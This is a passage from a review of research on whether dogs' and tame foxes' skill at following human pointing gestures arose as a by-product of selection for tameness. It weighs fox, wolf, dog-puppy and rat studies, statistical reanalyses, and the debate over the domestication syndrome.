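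In their reply, Hare and Tomasello did not answer the point about hands, though it would not be hard to test. The experimenter could stand beside the empty bowl and point across at the full one, or put a marker on the full bowl and take her hand away before the fox chooses, as researchers have done with puppies. A fox that is only attracted to hands should fail both tests.

### The same age at different stages

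Udell and colleagues object that the tame and unselected kits were the same age but at different stages of development. All the kits were at least two months old, so the unselected ones had passed their sensitive period, which ends at about 45 days, while many of the tame ones were still in theirs. An animal in its sensitive period needs less experience of people to change its behaviour, so the play sessions before the test may have changed the tame kits' behaviour more. The dog puppies were also in their sensitive period, which would explain why they and the tame foxes did equally well.

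Differences in stress hormones make the comparison more uneven. In foxes, corticosteroid levels rise sharply between two and four months of age, the same ages at which Hare and colleagues tested them. Trut found that the rise comes later in foxes from more advanced stages of selection. The unselected kits may therefore have faced an unfamiliar task just as they were becoming more reactive to stress.

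The objection fits the toy test less well. All the kits in it were three to four months old. The tame line's sensitive period ends at about 12 weeks in some pups and later in others, so many of the tame kits may also have passed the end of theirs, yet they still followed the person's choice. Being in the sensitive period on the day of the test cannot explain why those kits did so. They would still have had more weeks to learn about people than unselected kits. If they went through the usual tameness tests, they had met a hand offering food at one month and again at two months, both within their sensitive period. An unselected pup on the same schedule would have had only the first meeting during its sensitive period.

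Even if Udell and colleagues are right, selection for tameness could still have improved the foxes' scores as a by-product, by lengthening the sensitive period. Their objection undermines the claim that the tame foxes inherited better social cognition, and it raises the possibility that the advantage is temporary. A comparison of adult foxes could test this, preferably with both lines in intensive human care from the second or third week of life. If the difference disappeared in foxes that had all accepted people early, inherited differences in cognition would be an unlikely explanation for the tame foxes' better scores.

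### One tame line, tested once

No other team appears to have repeated the 2005 experiments. Hare and Tomasello conceded that year that there was little direct evidence that dogs' social skills came from a change in temperament, and that support for their hypothesis came largely from the fox experiments. They called for thorough comparisons between domestic animals and their wild ancestors.

Testing more kits from Novosibirsk would help with some of these problems. With 17 animals in each group, the chance of detecting a difference reaches 80% only when the true gap is about one standard deviation, which is large. But more kits would not make up for testing only one tame line. Foxes from the same line share ancestors, so anything unusual about those ancestors could show up in all of them.

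Chance can make two lines differ in traits unrelated to tameness. When few animals breed, some gene variants become more common and others disappear through luck, a process called *genetic drift*. Suppose a gene variant carried by a few of Belyaev's founders makes foxes more attentive to movement. If the tamest foxes of the early generations happened to carry it, their descendants would be more attentive, and it would look as though tameness had caused this.

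The likely size of such an effect depends on how inbred the line is. In standard theory, drift gives the averages of separate lines a variance of 2F times the trait's genetic variance. Here F is the inbreeding coefficient, the probability that an animal has inherited two copies of a gene from the same ancestor. Trut reports that the breeders kept F between 0.02 and 0.07, partly by bringing in foxes from commercial farms. With the illustrative heritability of 0.40 for gesture-reading, drift would typically move the line's average by

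√(2 × 0.02 × 0.40) ≈ 0.13 to √(2 × 0.07 × 0.40) ≈ 0.24

standard deviations. If those figures are right, luck of this kind is probably too weak to explain the whole difference between the lines. The cut to 100 foxes in the late 1990s, only a few years before Hare's tests, would have added to it.

The lines could also differ because neighbouring genes tend to pass to offspring together. Johnsson, Henriksen and Wright (2021) argue in *The neural crest cell hypothesis* that this effect is likely to be large in small populations such as the fox lines, so a trait that changes during selection for tameness need not be caused by the genes that affect tameness. If the foxes' skill arose this way, it would still be a by-product, but there would be less reason to expect the same in dogs or humans, where other variants may lie next to the genes for tameness.

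A second tame line, bred from different founders, would be the best protection against both problems. Breeding one would take decades.

### The foxes' Canadian ancestors

A separate dispute concerns whether Belyaev started with wild foxes in 1959 and domesticated them in ten generations, as popular accounts often say. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2019), in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*, traced his animals to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in eastern Canada, where people had bred foxes since the 1880s. Leo Frank, a fur industry promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start a Russian industry in 1928. In a genetic study of 24 foxes from the experiment, all the mitochondrial DNA, which passes from mother to offspring, came from Canadian lineages.

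The Canadian foxes were already unusually friendly. Photographs from 1922 show Frank feeding farm foxes and holding one in his arms. Farmers may not have set out to breed friendly animals, but according to the University of Illinois, nervous foxes became so stressed in captivity that they died or killed their young, which left farmers with foxes better suited to farm life. The experiment's leaders were not hiding this, since Trut had written in 1999 that the founders were tamer than wild foxes and that most came from a fur farm. However, Belyaev caused confusion by calling the unselected foxes "wild controls".

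The unselected foxes are not a wild baseline for social skill. Their ancestors had been farmed for some seventy years before the experiment began, and captivity had favoured calmer animals throughout that time. Their success in following a point may therefore come from an ability that wild foxes also have, or from this earlier selection. If it comes from the earlier selection, social skill began to improve as a by-product on the Canadian farms, and the 2005 comparison shows only the later part of that change. Testing this would require foxes that had wild parents but grew up calm around people.

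The founders' existing genetic variation matters less. Lord and colleagues think it explains why tameness changed so fast, and they compare the experiment to breeding a working line of dogs from animals that already do the job well. But selection normally works on existing variation, and the by-product explanation of dogs also relies on this. The foxes' history makes ten generations a poor guide to how long domestication from the wild takes, but it doesn't show that social skill could not follow from tameness.

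Lord and colleagues also mention three occasions on which a few foxes founded a new population: the start of the Canadian farms, the export to Russia and the start of Belyaev's experiment. They argue that chance could explain even large genetic differences between his tame and unselected foxes. However, both lines descend from foxes that had gone through the first two events, so chance could have made the lines differ only after they separated.

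The same critics accept that the tame foxes show inherited differences in social development, including the timing of the sensitive period, a finding that is important for the by-product hypothesis. They think this change is more like the difference between dog breeds that are easier and harder to socialise than the difference between dogs and wolves, which would make it a modest effect of selection for tameness.

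### The dispute over ears and coats

Lord and colleagues mainly challenged the idea of a *domestication syndrome*, a set of traits that domesticated mammals are said to share. Belyaev's foxes are its most famous example because white patches, floppy ears and curled tails appeared among them even though the breeders selected only for tameness. Lord and colleagues compared ten publications on the syndrome and found that no trait appeared in all of them. They proposed counting a trait as part of the syndrome only if it appears or quickly becomes more common when selection for tameness begins, is more common in the selected population, and is found most often in the tamest individuals.

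None of the foxes' physical traits met all three conditions. The table gives Lord and colleagues' findings for four of these traits. It also includes results for following a pointing gesture, to which the same conditions can be applied.

| Trait | Present before the experiment? | Tame line | Unselected line | More common in tamer individuals? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | Yes, on the Canadian farms | 12% | 1% | No data |
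| Curled tail | Unknown | 9% | 1% | No data |
| Ears slow to stand up | Yes, on the Canadian farms | 0.23% | 0.17% | No data |
| Brown mottling | Yes, on the Canadian farms | 0.45% | 0.09% | No data |
| Following a point | Unknown, but unselected kits can do it | Above chance, and higher | Above chance | Hare and colleagues compared the lines as groups |

The evidence that selection for tameness improved foxes' ability to follow a pointing gesture is about as strong as the evidence that it produced curled tails. Foxes in the tame line follow points better, but nobody tested the founders, and comparing group averages does not show whether the tamest foxes in a line are also the best at following points. Comparing individuals within a line would be the most useful test for social skill, because tameness and gesture-reading should go together among individuals if one causes the other, but not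 if the tame line became better at reading gestures by chance.

Trut and colleagues replied to Lord and colleagues, as did the archaeologist Melinda Zeder in *Straw Foxes* (2020). According to Gleeson and Wilson's review of the exchange in *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023), the replies defended both the syndrome and the rigour of the fox experiment. Zeder argued that signs of the syndrome in the founding foxes cannot be evidence that the syndrome does not exist. She has a point, since farming may have produced those signs by selecting for calmness earlier. But the Canadian farmers also deliberately bred for white markings, so we cannot tell from their foxes whether tameness was the cause. In *Reply to Zeder and Trut et al* (2020), subtitled "An Attractive Hypothesis in Need of Evidence", Lord and colleagues remained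 unpersuaded.

In *Defining the Domestication Syndrome* (2020), Wright and colleagues accepted some of the criticism of the fox experiment but thought the three conditions too strict. They argued that the syndrome is real and has a small core of traits, but that there is little evidence that the same genes cause them all. Johnsson and colleagues list the core traits as changes in tameness, body size and composition, brain size and composition, and colour. In *Brain Size Does Not Rescue Domestication Syndrome*, Lord, Larson and Karlsson answered that tameness is the only trait domestic animals clearly share, and that they share it because people use it to decide which animals count as domestic.

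Much of this dispute is irrelevant to social skill. Selection for tameness could make foxes better at reading people whether or not it also gives them white patches, and whether or not pigs and rabbits show the same changes. If the syndrome is real, other side effects of tameness are more believable, but each still needs its own evidence. Brain size is slightly relevant, because the doubt that Udell and colleagues based on dogs' smaller brains does not apply to the tame foxes, whose brains did not shrink.

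The *neural crest hypothesis* attributes the syndrome to changes in neural crest cells, which become pigment cells, parts of the face and part of the adrenal glands, the source of stress hormones. Adam Wilkins and colleagues proposed in 2014 that breeders who choose calm animals are selecting those in which fewer of these cells form or reach their destinations. In their account, this shortage changes how the adrenal glands develop, so the animal reacts less strongly to threats. It can also leave patches of skin without pigment and change the shape of the jaws and ears.

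Some of the fox evidence fits the neural crest hypothesis. Trut found that in foxes with a gene called Star, the cells that will become pigment cells start migrating about two days late. Many may die before they settle, leaving white patches. But this delay does not show that calmness has the same cause. Johnsson and colleagues object that several traits the hypothesis was meant to explain are not shared by all domestic animals. They add that genes active in the neural crest do many other jobs, so signs of selection on those genes are weak evidence for the hypothesis. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch defended their hypothesis in *The neural crest/domestication syndrome hypothesis, explained* (2021). According to Gleeson and Wilson, its supporters say it would be wrong if domestic animals did not have significantly fewer neural crest cells than their wild relatives.

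If the hypothesis is right, it partly explains why the foxes are calm, and it is relevant to their gesture-reading only through that calmness. Evidence against it would not change the 2005 results.

### Rats, and a way to use the foxes again

Belyaev's group tried the same kind of selection on other animals, including river otters and rats. The otters did badly in captivity. Trut reports that only 8 of 50 wild-caught animals contributed to the next generation, and Lord and colleagues report that the researchers gave up the experiment. The rats did better, and their behaviour changed significantly within 13 generations. According to *The domestication of the larynx*, selection for tameness alone also changed the rats' behaviour, physiology and brain chemistry in ways nobody had selected for.

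The rat results support the idea that selection for tameness has side effects, in a species only distantly related to foxes. These side effects are not evidence that tame rats understand people or each other better. Tests of social skill in the tame and aggressive rats would be valuable because the rats are a separate population with its own founders. If the tame rats also did better, the foxes' results would be much less likely to be due to chance. Rats would also be easier to breed in several independent lines, since a generation takes months instead of a year.

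Work on the rats also shows how to test whether two traits share a genetic cause. Researchers cross a tame line with an aggressive one and breed from the offspring. In the grandchildren, genes from the two lines appear in new combinations, so some animals inherit the genes for tameness without the genes for white spots. Lord and colleagues report that white spotting and low fear were not inherited together in these rats, which suggests that different genes were responsible. Johnsson and colleagues describe a similar result in chickens. Several traits seemed to have the same genetic source in the second generation after a cross, but further generations of breeding showed that they came from separate genes lying close together.

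The same method would work for gesture-reading in foxes. Between 2001 and 2004, the Novosibirsk researchers crossed their tame line with an aggressive one and then bred the offspring back to tame foxes. The University of Illinois reports that the descendants differed clearly in how much tame behaviour they had inherited. If someone raised such foxes alike and gave them a pointing test they could not pass just by being drawn to hands, the results could show whether the foxes that inherited tameness also inherited the skill. If the tame line's better scores were due to drift, the tamer descendants should not score better than the others. If they still did after several generations of crossing, the same genes would probably be affecting both traits, though this would not show how.

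## Dogs compared with wolves

Domestication has been changing dogs for more than 15,000 years, but unlike the fox breeders, the first dog keepers left no record of how they chose their animals. Researchers can only compare dogs with living wolves and infer from the differences what selection might have favoured.

### The 2002 experiments

In 2002, Brian Hare and three colleagues tested three explanations for dogs' skill at reading human gestures. Dogs might have inherited the skill from wolves, which hunt in groups and need to watch each other, in which case wolves should do as well as dogs. Each dog might instead learn it from living with people, in which case puppies that have seen little of people should do badly. The third explanation was that domestication produced the skill.

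The team gave the object choice task to seven adult dogs and seven adult wolves, all raised by people. To show which bowl held food, the experimenter pointed at it with her finger 10 to 15 cm away, pointed and looked at it, or pointed, looked and tapped on it. Dogs found more food than wolves with all three cues. Every dog beat chance on at least one cue, but no individual wolf did on any. As a group, the wolves beat chance when the experimenter pointed and looked but not when she also tapped, which should have made the task easier, though such inconsistencies are common with only seven animals.

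In a memory test, five dogs and five wolves saw where food was placed and had to wait before choosing. The two species did equally well, so the wolves did not do poorly on every task run by a human. The team also tested 32 puppies aged 9 to 26 weeks. Some lived with families, while others had spent their lives in a kennel and met people for only a few minutes a day. The kennel puppies followed gestures as well as those living with families, and older puppies did no better than younger ones.

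Hare and his colleagues concluded that dogs had acquired the skill during domestication. They also thought that dogs able to predict human behavior had probably been at an advantage, which would mean the skill was selected for directly. Their data support the first conclusion better than the second, because unmasking could also produce a skill that appears early and needs little experience. To distinguish direct selection from unmasking, the team suggested trying the same tasks on Belyaev's foxes. After the foxes passed, Hare switched to the by-product explanation.

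Other researchers disputed the comparison with wolves. Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, report that Udell's team found Hare's group had tested the wolves and dogs under different conditions. When Udell's team tested both species under the same conditions, some wolves did better than dogs. But the wolves' lead disappears if refusals don't count as errors.

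### Wolves raised by people

Hungarian and Austrian researchers hand-reared wolves to see when the difference appears. In 2008, Virányi and colleagues reported that four-month-old wolves could not follow a brief pointing gesture from a distance, but dogs of the same age could. A year later, Gácsi and colleagues compared the two species at three ages. They took the wolves from their mothers within ten days of birth, and the wolves lived in their handlers' homes for at least three months.

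At eight weeks the pups got an easy version of the pointing test, in which a kneeling experimenter pointed for one second with her fingertip about 30 cm from the bowl. The wolves chose correctly on 66% of trials and the dogs on 61%, a difference well within chance. But four of the 13 wolf pups never completed the test, even with a second attempt a week later, compared with one of the eight dogs. The wolves that finished struggled more than the dogs, took longer to look at the experimenter and bit the handler more often. At four months, with the finger more than 50 cm from the bowl, dogs performed above chance and wolves did not, but adult wolves did as well as adult dogs.

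The eight-week result is probably the least informative, because the cue was easy and the most difficult wolves dropped out. The other two results suggest that wolves can learn to follow a distant pointing gesture, but later than dogs do. Wolves also calm down with age, as unmasking would require. Yet among the younger animals, those that struggled less or looked at the experimenter sooner were no better at the task. With seven to nine animals in a group, only a very strong link would have shown up.

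Much of the later evidence comes from the Wolf Science Center in Ernstbrunn, Austria, where staff hand-raise wolves and dogs in the same way and keep them in packs, with daily human contact. Lampe, Bräuer and colleagues (2017), in *The effects of domestication and ontogeny on cognition in dogs and wolves*, compared 12 of these wolves with 14 dogs from the center and 12 pet dogs. The animals had to choose between two containers on a table, using one of three kinds of cue:

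- The experimenter called the animal and then looked or pointed at the right container.
- She reached for the right container or tried to open it, without addressing the animal.
- She hid under the table and gave a physical clue, for example by shaking both containers so that only the full one rattled.

Wolves and both groups of dogs followed the looks and points equally well, but none of them used the reaching. Only the wolves used the physical clues, although the experimenter disappearing under the table may have distracted the dogs.

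The center's dogs also spent more time than the wolves watching the table, yet they followed gestures no better. If friendliness helps animals read people by making them pay attention, the dogs' extra attention should have improved their performance. Perhaps these cues were too easy to reveal a benefit. The wolves were also unusually experienced: they were almost five years old on average and took behavioural tests every week. Lampe and colleagues accept that dogs may still have evolved to learn about human communication faster than wolves.

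### Salomons and colleagues' puppies

The largest comparison of dog and wolf puppies is by Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*. They tested 44 dog puppies and 37 wolf puppies, aged 5 to 18 weeks, on temperament, gesture-reading, memory and inhibition. They deliberately gave the wolves more human company. From 10 or 11 days of age, about three-quarters of the wolf puppies had people with them day and night, and the rest had them there for 12 hours a day. The dog puppies stayed with their mothers for about six weeks and their littermates for about eight, meeting people mainly during routine care, and then moved in with families.

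The biggest difference was in temperament. The odds of touching a stranger were 30 times higher in dogs than in wolves. Odds are the ratio of how often something happens to how often it doesn't. For example, if 10% of wolf pups had touched the stranger, odds 30 times higher would mean about 77% of the dogs did.

Dogs also read gestures better than wolves did. They followed a pointing gesture on 78% of trials, against 62% for wolves. In a second test, the experimenter marked the correct bowl by putting an arbitrary object beside it, and dogs chose that bowl on 78% of trials, against 57% for wolves. Scientific American reported that dog puppies were twice as likely to understand pointing. That is right for the odds of a correct choice, which were about 2.2 times as high for dogs, but their share of correct choices was only about a quarter higher.

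The dogs and wolves did not differ in memory or inhibition. The memory result makes it unlikely that the wolves were too upset to look for food. The inhibition result counts against the idea that dogs read gestures better because they have more self-control, at least at this age.

The dogs came from Canine Companions, an organisation that breeds assistance dogs, so their recent ancestors had probably been selected for working with people. Some of their advantage over wolves could therefore have arisen long after domestication.

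#### What the marker adds

Miklósi and Topál's objection to the fox experiment, about attraction to hands, does not apply to the marker test, because there is no hand beside the bowl when the animal chooses. The animal also cannot rely on having learned at home that arms lead to food, because it has no experience of a block of wood indicating where food is. To do well, it has to connect what the experimenter just did with where the food is.

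The test does not rule out a related explanation, that dogs are drawn to things people have handled. The tame foxes preferred a toy that a person had touched, and a puppy with the same preference would go to the marked bowl. Clive Wynne, who co-wrote the 2022 reanalysis, similarly told Chambers in *Dogs tune into people in ways even human-raised wolves don’t* that dogs probably explore objects near people more because they are happier being close to a person.

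Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, re-examined the recordings of the 13 puppies that had not yet left their litters. Before a correct choice, they touched the pointing hand on only 2 of 55 trials and the marker on 3 of 66. None did so on its first trial with either cue. So the puppies were heading for the bowl, not for the hand or the marker. This weakens the objection but does not remove it, because a puppy attracted to the marker would arrive at the bowl next to it and might smell the food before touching anything else. A useful follow-up would have the experimenter handle objects beside both bowls but use only one as a signal.

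#### Home life or species

Hansen Wheat and colleagues reanalysed the pointing scores, comparing the wolves separately with the 13 dog puppies still in their litters and the 18 that had moved in with families. Only the puppies living with families, which were older, did significantly better than the wolves. The researchers inferred instead that life in a human home, not domestication, explained the difference.

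The data don't establish that. According to their model, the odds of a correct choice were 2.9 times as high in the older puppies as in the wolves, and 1.5 times as high in the younger ones, but the true value of the second figure could be anywhere from about 0.8 to 3. Thirteen puppies are too few to tell whether the younger dogs were as good as the older ones or no better than wolves.

In their reply, Salomons and colleagues compared the same 13 puppies, averaging under eight weeks old, with 13 wolves of about 12 weeks. The puppies were right on 71% of pointing trials and the wolves on 58%, a difference that is only just significant, and only in a one-tailed test. The difference was much clearer on marker trials, where the puppies were right 86% of the time and the wolves 56%. All 13 puppies chose correctly on their first marker trial, which had a 1 in 8,192 chance of happening if they were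 guessing.

Hansen Wheat and colleagues did not reanalyse the marker test, so the best evidence for an early difference still stands. Life in a human home cannot easily explain that difference, because these puppies had not yet been placed in one. The result also fits poorly with the Two Stage Hypothesis, which requires animals to learn what human actions predict, although even a kennel puppy has had a few weeks to notice that people bring food.

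#### Does temperament explain the difference?

In the original analysis, a puppy's willingness to approach a stranger no longer predicted how well it read gestures once the statistical model included species. This seems to count against the by-product hypothesis. If friendliness reveals the skill, friendlier animals should read gestures better, and species should matter only because dogs are friendlier than wolves.

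But Hansen Wheat and colleagues point out that species was not significant in that model either. They compared three models of the pointing scores using the AIC, which measures how badly a model fits and adds a penalty of 2 for each extra quantity estimated, so a lower AIC is better.

| What the model includes | AIC |
|---|---|
| Willingness to approach a stranger | 404.25 |
| Species | 404.75 |
| Both | 405.55 |

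Adding species to the first model improves the fit by 0.7, and adding willingness to the second improves it by 1.2. Neither gain is large enough to offset the penalty for adding a variable. Once a model includes one of these variables, the other adds almost nothing, because nearly all the bold puppies were dogs and nearly all the wary ones were wolves. Salomons and colleagues agreed in 2023 that these data cannot separate the two explanations.

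The result is therefore not evidence for or against the by-product hypothesis. If domestication made all dogs friendly and that made them all better at reading people, there would be little variation within either species for a model to detect. The informative animals would be bold wolves and shy dogs, and there were too few of both. Twelve other wolf pups were too nervous around strangers to provide any data.

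Hansen Wheat and colleagues go further and argue that willingness to approach is enough to explain the scores, even if dogs don't have better communication skills. Salomons and colleagues have a good answer to the simplest version of this argument. An animal has to approach a bowl whether or not it chooses correctly, and both bowls were the same distance from the experimenter. The memory test required the same approach, and wolves did as well on it as dogs.

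They also cite a control in which the experimenter was closer to one bowl but pointed at the other, so the correct choice was the bowl further from her. The wolves did not avoid the nearer bowl, which suggests that they were not keeping away from her. But the dogs scored the same as the wolves, which counts slightly against the claim that dogs are good at following pointing, since an animal with that skill should have chosen the further bowl more often.

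Fear alone therefore seems a poor explanation of the wolves' scores, because it would have to be strong enough to stop them using a gesture but too weak to stop them fetching food they remembered. A lack of interest in people fits better. A wolf can find remembered food while ignoring the person in the room, but it has to notice the person to follow a point. The dog puppies also made much more eye contact than the wolves. This explanation would still count as unmasking, because wolves would have the ability to follow gestures but pay too little attention to people to use it.

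### Skills inherited from wolves

The studies conflict less when the results are set out by age. The number of animals is in brackets.

| Age | Cue | Dogs | Wolves | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 weeks | Brief point near the bowl | 61% (7) | 66% (9) | Gácsi and colleagues |
| Up to 9 weeks | Point | 71% (13) | 60% (5) | Salomons and colleagues |
| Up to 9 weeks | Marker | 86% (13) | 57% (5) | Salomons and colleagues |
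| 4 months | Brief point further away | Above chance (7) | At chance (7) | Gácsi and colleagues |
| Adult | Brief point further away | Above chance (8) | Above chance (8) | Gácsi and colleagues |
| Adult | Look or point | Above chance (22) | Above chance (11) | Lampe and colleagues |

Apart from the easy test at eight weeks, dogs do better when young, and wolves catch up if they spend years around people.

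The adult wolves' success supports the *Canine Cooperation Hypothesis* of Range and Virányi, who argue that dogs inherited their cooperative skills from wolves. *Wolves lead and dogs follow, but they both cooperate with humans* (2019) argues that because wolves raise their young, hunt and defend their territory together, the ancestors of dogs already had what they needed to work with a partner, and domestication did not have to create anything new. As further evidence, Hansen Wheat and colleagues cite some hand-raised wolf puppies that, at eight weeks old, responded to a stranger's cues in a cooperative game without training.

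If dogs' skills came from wolves, dogs should not be better than wolves at dealing with their own species, and in one comparison they were worse. Range and Virányi let six-month-old wolves and dogs watch another animal open a box. The wolves readily opened it afterwards, but the dogs failed. Range and Virányi think dogs came to depend less on each other once they lived alongside people, and so lost some of their motivation or ability to learn from each other.

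This view is close to unmasking, because in both cases the skill existed before dogs did. The main difference is that Range and Virányi think domestication only had to make dogs accept humans as partners. On either view, friendliness redirected a skill that pack life had produced, which leaves open whether that skill arose through direct selection for social intelligence.

The puppy results are harder to explain on the inheritance view. Salomons's wolf puppies had far more human company than the dog puppies and still did worse, so either wolves come to accept humans later or less completely than dogs do, or dogs have some other early advantage.

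In their 2005 reply to Hare and Tomasello, Miklósi and Topál argued that reduced fear could not explain several other changes in dogs, including attachment to their owners, barking and gazing at people's faces. Losing its fear of humans does not give an animal a reason to seek them out or to get upset when a particular person leaves. *Dogs as a model to study the emergence of concept manipulation skills* adds that dogs are much more sensitive than wolves to signals that a person is addressing them, such as eye contact.

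Attachment is the most disputed difference between dogs and wolves. Gácsi and colleagues wrote in 2009 that even intensively socialised wolves do not become attached to their caretakers. Hansen Wheat and colleagues later reported that 23-week-old hand-raised wolves behaved much like dogs in a standard attachment test. Critics did not dispute these findings but thought they could not show that the trait was older than domestication. Even if wolves can form attachments, Miklósi and Topál have a point about motivation. Less fear would have allowed dogs to keep company with humans, but something else made them want to.

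### Less fear, more sociability or more deference

Dogs' behaviour towards people could reflect selection for at least three dispositions. The first is reduced fear, as in the emotional reactivity hypothesis. The second is *hypersociability*, an exaggerated desire for social contact, which some researchers trace to particular genetic variants. The third is *deference*, a willingness to yield to a higher-ranking individual without a challenge and to let that individual lead.

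The evidence that dogs are less fearful than wolves in general is mixed. In *Decreased risk-proneness with increasing age*, Jean-Joseph, Kortekaas and colleagues (2025) tested whether 13 wolves and 15 dogs at Ernstbrunn would take meat from a bowl in front of a noisy spinning disc, once alone and once with a familiar person. They expected the dogs to be bolder, but boldness depended on age instead. Older animals of both species approached faster, and both species were more likely to take the meat when the familiar person was there. Earlier studies had found dogs less afraid of new things than wolves, but also less willing to give up a certain piece of kibble for a gamble on meat or nothing. But dogs have clearly lost the fear of unfamiliar people, which is what Salomons and colleagues measured.

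*Deference or sociability* (Capitain, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, 2026) reviews the case that dogs are more sociable than wolves and the case that they are more deferential. Dogs stay closer to people than wolves do and spend longer in contact with them, which is consistent with greater sociability. But dogs also accept restraint more readily, wait for a person to go first, obey commands and give up objects on request. When people greet them, dogs often lick their noses, yawn or lower their ears, which can be signs of stress or submission.

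Early dogs that deferred to people would have been less dangerous and easier to manage. Deference could also have come from life with other dogs. Wolves share food fairly tolerantly and tend to make up after a fight, while dogs compete for scraps, guard them against lower-ranking dogs and avoid each other after conflicts. This is evidence against the version of the emotional reactivity hypothesis in which dogs became more tolerant in general. By the definition used here, dogs are friendlier than wolves towards people but apparently not towards each other.

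#### Greetings through a fence

A dog might stay beside a person out of affection or out of obedience, so friendly encounters are a poor way to tell sociability from deference. In *Differences in dogs’ and wolves’ human-directed greeting behaviour*, Capitain, Wirobski and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of the difference in the animals' faces. They filmed 11 wolves and 11 dogs at Ernstbrunn during one-minute greetings through a fence, one with a trainer the animal had a close bond with and one with someone it merely knew. The people could talk to the animals but not touch them.

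Dogs stayed closer to the person, looked at them more and wagged their tails more than wolves did. Only two of twelve facial movements differed between the species, but wolves held their ears forward for longer, a posture that researchers link to attention and confidence. Dogs more often turned their ears sideways or downwards, which can mean submission or uncertainty. Both species spent more time near the trainer than near the other person, so neither sought company indiscriminately.

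The team also filmed the people's faces, and a coder recorded their expressions without knowing which species each person was looking at. The eight women made more frequent and more intense expressions towards dogs than towards wolves, and smiled at dogs for longer. They worked at a center whose staff try to treat the two species alike, they knew they were being filmed, and each greeting lasted only a minute.

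This bias is a problem for many comparisons of dogs and wolves, because experimenters can always see which animal they are testing. A person who smiles more at dogs may put them at ease during a test. Dogs that have been smiled at all their lives may also have learned that human faces are worth watching. Dogs and wolves raised with the same routine may therefore still have had different experiences of people. The dogs' behavior could also cause the smiling, since people tend to smile at a dog that presses against the fence and wags its tail, and the study could not establish which came first. Age further complicates the comparison. The wolves were 7 to 14 years old and the dogs 1 to 9, so their ages barely overlapped, although the analysis allowed for age.

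#### A tug of war over food

The 2026 experiment by Capitain and colleagues used a conflict instead. Eleven dogs and 12 wolves learned to pull a rope to bring food towards them on a sliding board. In some trials the animal's trainer held a rope at the other end and looked on in a friendly way, letting the animal pull or taking the food before it arrived. In others she leaned forward with an angry face, protested loudly and, if the animal pulled, pulled back for three seconds. Afterwards she stood by the fence for two minutes with a neutral expression.

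Deferential dogs should have backed off when the trainer objected, then kept their distance from her or tried to make peace. Dogs that mainly wanted company should have taken little notice of a mild quarrel.

The results were mixed. Dogs and wolves pulled for about the same share of the time in the friendly trials, but in the conflict the dogs pulled less, and they let go and started again more often. Dogs refused to come back for the second conflict three times, and wolves never did. These findings fit deference. But the dogs also approached the rope faster than the wolves, even after a conflict, and were no more likely to give up completely. They spent more time near the trainer afterwards whether or not there had been a conflict, which fits sociability.

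This time the team checked the trainers' behaviour. The trainers' voices, posture and gaze did not differ between dogs and wolves, but they pulled for longer against wolves, probably because the wolves would not let go.

The design made deference hard to detect. Trainers had taught the animals to pull the rope, so a dog that wanted to please people may have hesitated because it was trying to obey two conflicting instructions, to pull the rope and to leave it alone. The trainers also held back during the conflict to avoid damaging their relationship with the animals, so it is unclear how seriously the animals took it. Signs of stress did not increase during the conflict, and both species wagged their tails more. Capitain and colleagues suggest using a task the animals have not been taught and a stronger conflict, although a stronger conflict would be ethically difficult.

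### Different dispositions may bring different skills

An animal that defers to people needs to know what they want it to do, so it should pay attention to commands, to signs of approval and displeasure, and to whether a message is meant for it. It has less reason to work out what a person knows, or to learn by watching someone who is ignoring it. Dogs fit this description quite well. They tend to disregard gestures that are not addressed to them, and Kaminski and Nitzschner think they take pointing as an order. Lampe and colleagues report that wolves follow a human gaze not meant for them more often than dogs do, and seem to learn more from watching others solve a task.

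An animal that craves company needs to know who is available and how to keep their attention, so it should watch people often and have many chances to learn about them. But wanting contact with people does not guarantee understanding them. People with Williams-Beuren syndrome, a genetic condition, are exceptionally sociable, yet they often have trouble recognising when someone is angry or upset. Dogs do respond appropriately to negative expressions, so if selection made them hypersociable, this skill must have had some additional source.

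The distinction affects how much we can learn about dogs from the foxes. Belyaev's breeders selected for less fear and more sociability, but did not test whether a fox would give up its food or wait for permission. If dogs follow a point because they are used to doing what people want, the foxes may have reached a similar score for a different reason.

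## Differences among dogs

Nearly all the friendly puppies that Salomons and colleagues tested were dogs and nearly all the wary ones were wolves, so their study could not separate the effect of temperament from the effect of species. Comparing dogs with each other avoids this problem, because a shy Labrador and a bold one share the same history of domestication. If friendliness brings skill at reading people, the bold one should tend to follow gestures better, and so should its relatives, to the extent that friendliness runs in families. Dogs and wolves also differ in many ways besides temperament, and testing more of each does not help show which difference matters. In a comparison among dogs, each additional animal provides a further test of whether friendliness and skill are linked.

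Finding no link between friendliness and skill at following human gestures among dogs would not refute the by-product hypothesis. Unmasking predicts a link only where some animals are wary enough to do badly, and most dogs that finish a laboratory test are at ease with strangers. A link would support the hypothesis only if it were genetic, because experience could also produce one. A puppy that many people have handled may become both bolder and better at following hand gestures.

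### Point-following in assistance-dog puppies

In 2021 Emily Bray, Evan MacLean and colleagues estimated how much of the variation in puppies' social skills is genetic. They tested 375 puppies aged 8 to 10 weeks from Canine Companions, which also supplied the dogs for Salomons's study. According to Popular Science's *Puppies are born ready to communicate with people*, 23 were golden retrievers, 98 were Labradors and 254 were crosses between the two. Canine Companions has pedigrees going back decades, so the researchers knew how closely the puppies were related.

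Smithsonian magazine's *Puppies Are Born Ready to Communicate With Humans* describes four tasks. In two, a person showed which cup hid food by pointing at it or placing a small yellow block beside it. The puppies chose correctly 67% of the time on average, compared with 49% when nobody gave a cue, and they did not improve over about a dozen trials. In the third task, a person talked to the puppies in a high-pitched voice for 30 seconds, and they looked at her face for about six seconds. In the fourth, the puppies got a container they could not open and glanced at the person nearby for only about a second.

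If closely related dogs score more alike than distantly related ones, and a shared upbringing does not explain it, the similarity is probably genetic. On this basis, the team attributed to genetic differences more than 40% of the variation in following a pointing gesture and in looking at the talking person's face, but less than 20% in the other tasks. Bridgett vonHoldt, a geneticist who was not involved, told Smithsonian that 40% was very high for such a complex trait, since the heritability of behaviour in well-studied animals such as pigs is usually in the 20s or 30s.

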